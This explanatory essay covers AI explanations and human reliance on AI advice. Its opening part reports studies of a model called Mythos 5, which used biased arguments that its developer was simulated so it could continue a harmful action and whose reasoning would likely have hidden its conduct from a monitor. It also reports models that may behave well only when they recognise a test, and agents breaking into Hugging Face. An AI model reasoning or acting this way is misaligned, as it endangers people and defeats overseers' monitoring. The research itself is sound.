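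All of the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more bad arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

This is good evidence that the reasoning was biased, but weaker evidence that the bias caused the action. The researchers counted the arguments in answers to direct questions, and made only a preliminary check for similar arguments in the chain of thought. When models continued with the action in the replays, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model. In the rest, the model may have pursued the task without considering the harm.

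The institute suspects that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them complete tasks, but it did not have the information about training needed to test this. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers a theoretical reason to expect it. Suppose that breaking a safety rule earns a model an extra reward *g*, a monitor detects the violation with probability *p*, and the penalty is *c*. In this simple case, breaking the rule pays on average if

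$$g > p\,c$$

If a violation earns 10 extra points and the monitor deducts 30 points for one violation in five, each violation still gains 4 points on average. Training then favours the violation and any reasoning that leads to it, even if nobody scores the reasoning. Baum shows how motivated reasoning could arise, but only a study of Anthropic's training could establish that it arose this way in Mythos 5.

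Newer Claude models mostly behaved better in a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of its runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, that is, of whether it acts as its developers intend. Newer Claude models considered this much more often. More replays of the same kind cannot easily settle the question, because a model may recognise the replay as a test too.

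Biased reasoning also makes a chain of thought less useful for monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, in which the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's reasoning made the conduct look acceptable. Mythos 5 did write down its reasons, unlike the models that took shortcuts without mentioning them, but the reasons were bad.

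### Explanations for courts, regulators and users

A bank that used a language model to refuse loans would still have to give applicants the true reasons by law. The model's own explanation would not be enough, because the bank would have no evidence that it was true, and the hint and addition studies give good reason to doubt it.

Replaying the decision would give a court better evidence. The bank could run the applicant's case 100 times unchanged and 100 times with her debts removed. If the refusals fell from 90 to 20, her debts clearly mattered, whatever reasons the model had written. The bank would need to have kept the whole conversation, the same version of the model and its settings. It would also have to choose which facts to change, so the applicant's lawyer or an independent expert should be able to propose others. The replays would show which facts mattered but might not reveal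 the reasoning linking them to the refusal.

Independent investigations are expensive and can require the developer's cooperation. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that they used about $400,000 of computing credits and returned to the company twice, partly to get more complete data. UK AISI also needed Anthropic's agreement to read the unedited reasoning of its models. A regulator with legal powers could arrange such an investigation, but a loan applicant could not.

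A regulator could also use evidence that is too general to settle one person's case. It could have a monitor search thousands of chains of thought for signs of discrimination, and ask the developer whether training had put any pressure on what the model wrote in them. With access to the weights, its auditors could look for neurons that respond to an applicant's ethnicity, then intervene on those neurons to see whether decisions changed. The auditors could miss a bias spread across many neurons, so finding none would not prove that the model was fair.

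Ordinary users usually have only the model's own explanation, and sometimes a summary of its chain of thought. The explanation can still be useful if they can check its reasons separately, such as a claim that a contract contains a particular clause. A user who wants to know what influenced a chatbot's advice can start a new conversation, change one fact and ask again several times. But an applicant refused by a bank depends on the bank to run such a test and report the results honestly.

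## Whether explanations help people judge and contest decisions

A loan officer might use the explanation of a credit score to decide whether to follow the score, and the applicant might use it to decide whether to appeal. Researchers have run many experiments on decisions like the officer's, but far fewer on decisions like the applicant's. In most of these experiments, explanations made people somewhat more willing to follow an AI system but hardly better at noticing when it was wrong. The main exceptions are experiments where the explanation made the system's answer easier to check.

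### How researchers measure reliance

The most obvious measure is the accuracy of the final decision, which researchers compare with the accuracy of the person and the system each working alone. They call it complementary performance when the two together are more accurate than either. Without it, a bank that cared only about accuracy would do better to leave the decision to whichever of the two was more accurate.

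Overall accuracy can hide two opposite mistakes, rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate them by having people decide twice, before and after they see the advice. This gives two measures:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to follow correct advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met correct advice}}$$

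$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

Suppose a loan officer wants to refuse ten good customers, and a program correctly recommends accepting them. If she changes her mind about six, her relative AI reliance is 0.6. Suppose she also wants to accept ten other good customers, and the program wrongly recommends refusing them. If she keeps to her decision on three, her relative self-reliance is 0.3. An explanation that raises the first number and lowers the second may only have made her more likely to follow the program, whether it is right or wrong.

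Researchers can also test understanding directly by asking participants to predict the system's output for a new case. This test measures something close to intelligibility, one half of Floridi's principle, but people can do well on it without making better decisions.

### Advice without explanations

People can rely too heavily on AI advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments in which participants solving puzzles could consult a chatbot that researchers had secretly set to give some wrong answers. Participants solved about 46 percent of the puzzles without a chatbot, 71 percent when it was right and about 31 percent when it was wrong. In the first study, those who opened the chat followed about 80 percent of its wrong answers.

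Telling people how accurate a system is may not change their behaviour much. Buijsman cites a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, in which participants agreed with a model 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent of the time when told it was 60 percent accurate.

Buijsman also cites the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues as evidence that people ignore good advice. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent after advice from a system with 86 percent accuracy. But Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that the system was right about exactly half of them. Anyone who had followed all its advice would have scored 50 percent, so participants lost nothing overall by trusting themselves.

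Another well-known experiment also needs a more cautious reading. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to pick job candidates with good mathematical ability. Some worked alone, while others had a system that was right about 75 or 85 percent of candidates, or a perfect one. The table leaves out the perfect system:

| Assistance | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per application |
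|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate system | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate system | 74.4% | 19 seconds |

The difference between 75.4 and 74.4 percent could easily be due to chance, though people often cite it as proof that a better system leads to worse decisions. Recruiters with the weaker system also did better on a second score, which took their confidence into account, but that result was only borderline significant. The difference in time is more convincing. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the better system would have been right 85 percent of the time had they copied it. The recruiters' instructions also praised the better system more warmly, so the praise, rather than the system's accuracy, may have changed their behaviour.

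Dell'Acqua explains that difference with a simple model. Let a correct decision be worth 1. A recruiter can examine an application at a cost of *C* and be sure of the right answer, or accept the answer that the system makes more likely, which is wrong with probability *q*. Examining the application is worthwhile if

$$1 - C > 1 - q, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad C < q$$

If examining an application takes an effort of 0.2, it is worth doing when the system is wrong 25 percent of the time but not when it is wrong 15 percent of the time. An explanation that reduced the effort to 0.1 would make examining it worthwhile in both cases.

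### What explanations add

Schemmer and colleagues gave a second group of participants the same kind of advice, along with explanations in which LIME highlighted the words that had counted for or against a review.

| | Advice only | Advice and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
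| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |

The explanations helped people accept correct advice but did not significantly change how often they resisted wrong advice. The change in accuracy differed significantly between the groups, but their final accuracy did not. Part of the apparent benefit came from the second group's lower starting point.

Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI systems in those studies were more accurate alone than either the people they advised or the two working together. In one study, people alone classified 51 percent of hotel reviews correctly, the AI system 87 percent, and the two together 75 percent. In such a study, anything that persuades people to follow the system will raise their accuracy, even if it does not help them judge the advice.

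Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI system were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Every assisted group saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and some groups also saw explanations. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the system 84 percent. People working with the system reached 89 percent without explanations and 88 percent with them. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other tasks either.

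Explaining the recommended answer improved people's accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions when the system was right and reduced it when the system was wrong. For book reviews, it helped even when the system was wrong, perhaps because most people found those mistakes easy to spot. The researchers also tried explanations written by a person. For the logic questions, they wrote a supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, so a convincing argument was little evidence that the answer was right.

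Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much explanations helped. One group of beer reviewers saw human-written explanations, which also gave reasons for the other answer when the system was unsure. In that group, 70 percent called the assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the system's confidence, but the group with explanations did not make significantly better decisions.

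Other types of explanation have had similar problems. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), when the AI gave wrong advice, people who saw example-based explanations were less likely to keep their own correct answer than people who saw no explanation. Buijsman cites several experiments in which feature attributions or counterfactuals brought little or no improvement. Simpler information sometimes works better. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment with hotel reviews and found that people were better at telling when to rely on the model if they were told its accuracy than if they were shown highlighted words.

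### When people can see the whole model

LIME and similar methods can misrepresent a model, which might explain these disappointing results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided that problem by using a model that people could read. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple weighted formula. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predicted prices. The formula used either eight facts or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. All groups received the same predictions, so any difference between them came from how the model was presented.

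People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The researchers also tested whether people could catch a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

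Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. People had also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, in which they estimated all the prices before seeing the model.

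A readable model may not by itself protect people from bad decisions. A careful developer can find a fault by reading a model, as the asthma rule in the pneumonia data shows, but the apartment experiments suggest that an ordinary user with a dozen cases to get through may miss such a fault.

### Explanations that make answers easier to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier explanations failed because using them was about as much work as doing the task alone. They tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested one, correctly 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the system's route drawn on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

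Following a drawn route through a large maze is much easier than finding one. In a small maze the explanation saves little work, so the researchers expected it to make little difference. They also tested written directions ("left, up, right"), which are harder to use because the reader has to trace them on the maze. How hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much people were paid for correct answers all affected how often they accepted wrong suggestions. This fits Dell'Acqua's model, in which people check the system when the loss they expect from trusting it outweighs the effort of checking.

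Buijsman cites two more positive results. In a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues, the explanations were also designed to make the system's answers easier to check. In Spatola's *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024), people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who received only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it when it became less accurate. The other participants received what Buijsman calls explanations but Spatola calls instructions. Instructions for solving a puzzle let people work out the answer themselves, and don't have to describe how the chatbot reached its answer.

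In all three studies, the explanation made the answer easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues, from a review of earlier experiments, that explanations help people make better decisions only if they help them verify the AI system's answer, and that most explanations do not.

A credit score is much harder to check than a route through a maze. A person can see whether a wall blocks the route, but a loan officer cannot see from a SHAP chart whether an applicant would repay. If the chart shows that the applicant's debts lowered her score by 35 points, the officer can check whether the debts are hers. An explanation might therefore help the officer catch an error in the records without making the officer any better at judging the prediction.

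Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for example with a checklist or a timer that prevents a quick answer. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a study in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such techniques on 200 people. In some conditions, the techniques improved performance more than explanations did. A bank could similarly ask its officers to record their own judgement before they see the score, though this would take up some of the time the program was meant to save.

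### Explanations in fluent prose

A language model can write a persuasive explanation for almost any answer. In terms of Dell'Acqua's model, the explanation may convince the reader that the answer is unlikely to be wrong without making the answer easier to check. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. It proposes giving supportive explanations only when a user's trust is low.

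*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of advice from a system that combined several types of data. Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points among participants who saw one overall recommendation and by 3.8 among those who saw the advice broken down. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong. If a system is usually right, people who follow it more often will score better even if they cannot tell the difference.

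Giving users the underlying evidence along with explanations may help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants had access to both. Those who used the explanations more tended to trust the AI system more, while those who used the evidence more tended to trust it less. One participant reported checking the system's claims out of distrust. These correlations do not show that providing evidence makes people more careful, because perhaps only people who are already suspicious look at it.

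### The "false hope" in health care

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer a "false hope" to doctors and patients. In one of their examples, a model diagnoses pneumonia and a heat map highlights part of the chest X-ray. Doctors may assume the model relied on the signs they would look for there, when it may have relied on an irrelevant texture. Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that such explanations cannot reassure anyone about an individual patient's diagnosis, and recommended testing the model thoroughly instead. They accepted that explanations can help developers and auditors examine a model as a whole.

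Clinical results cited by other researchers give this warning some support. In one study listed by Bansal and colleagues, doctors predicted dangerously low blood oxygen better with an AI system that explained its predictions than without it, but no better than the system alone. The AUC was 0.66 for doctors alone, 0.78 for doctors with the system, and 0.81 for the system alone. Buijsman also lists a 2023 study by Nagendran and colleagues, on prescribing by intensive-care doctors, among those that found little or no benefit.

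One reply is that some explanations direct a doctor to evidence she can judge for herself. If a heat map draws a radiologist's attention to a shadow she had overlooked, she can examine the shadow without knowing how the model used it. The map then helps her diagnose the patient, although she still does not understand the model. This reply is better than repeating the objection to relying on accuracy alone, that test results do not show whether a model is wrong about a particular patient. A misleading heat map would not show this either.

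Researchers found the asthma rule by examining a model as a whole, which Ghassemi and colleagues do not object to, so the rule does not conflict with their criticism of explanations in medicine.

### The people whom decisions affect

The participants in these experiments were judging reviews, apartments, mazes or other people, whereas a refused applicant has to decide whether the refusal was a mistake, whether to appeal and what to change before applying again. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people and 20 of the refusals are mistakes. A good explanation would lead more of those 20 to appeal without encouraging many of the other 80 to do so. Asking all 100 whether the explanation was clear or fair would not measure this.

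The results for decision-makers may not hold for applicants. An applicant knows her own finances better than the loan officer does, so she can easily check a stated debt or missed payment. But she sees only one decision. Participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues labelled up to 50 reviews and learned after each one whether they had been right, so they could notice patterns in the system's behaviour.

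The information she needs also depends on her objection. Ploug and Holm, cited by Buijsman, hold that people should be able to contest the data behind a decision, possible bias, the system's performance and its role in the decision. To correct the data, she needs her records. To show bias, she usually needs other people's results, and to question the system's performance, she needs its error rates. To contest its role, she needs to know the bank's procedure. An explanation of her own score can suggest where to look, but on its own it establishes little about bias, performance or the system's role. The explanation matters most if she accepts the facts but objects to the reasoning.

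An unfaithful explanation can leave a loan applicant worse off than no explanation. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that cites "employment stability" although its model does not use it. An applicant who believed this might stay another year in a job she dislikes and be no closer to getting the loan. Even faithful explanations can be unhelpful. In another of their examples, a lender lists the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval.

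Martens and colleagues also warn that explanations can create an illusion of accountability. In the hotel review experiment, explanations did not increase trust, but participants who trusted the system more were less likely to resist its wrong advice. If refused applicants behave the same way, a reassuring letter could reduce justified appeals. The bank would then see fewer complaints and might conclude that its program was making fewer mistakes.

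### Two readings of the disappointing results

These experiments could mean that explanations do not help people make better decisions, or that current methods do not really explain. Buijsman prefers the second reading. In the studies he cites, people who saw explanations were usually no better at predicting the system's outputs, whereas most philosophers think that someone who has grasped an explanation should be able to predict them better. If participants never understood the system, the experiments provide little evidence about whether understanding it would help them.

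The apartment experiments are the strongest evidence against this reading. The explanation was the model itself, so it was faithful, and people who saw the two-fact formula did predict its outputs better. They still made no better use of its advice. But people can understand a model without knowing when it is wrong. To spot an error, someone who knows that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom must also realise that a third bathroom adds much less than that to the value of a one-bedroom apartment. An estate agent would have known this, but many of the participants may not have.

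The positive results do not prove Buijsman right either. The researchers simulated the AI system in the maze studies, and the drawn route showed whether its answer was right, but not how a real model had found it. The radiologist who examines an overlooked shadow benefits in the same way. These cases show that people decide better when they can check an answer, and they can do that without knowing how the system works.

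A better test would give experts a faithful explanation, confirm that they could predict the model's outputs, and then check whether they catch mistakes that the explanation exposes, as the pneumonia rules exposed the error about asthma. If experienced doctors understood such a model and still sent asthmatic patients home, the explanation methods would be much harder to blame.
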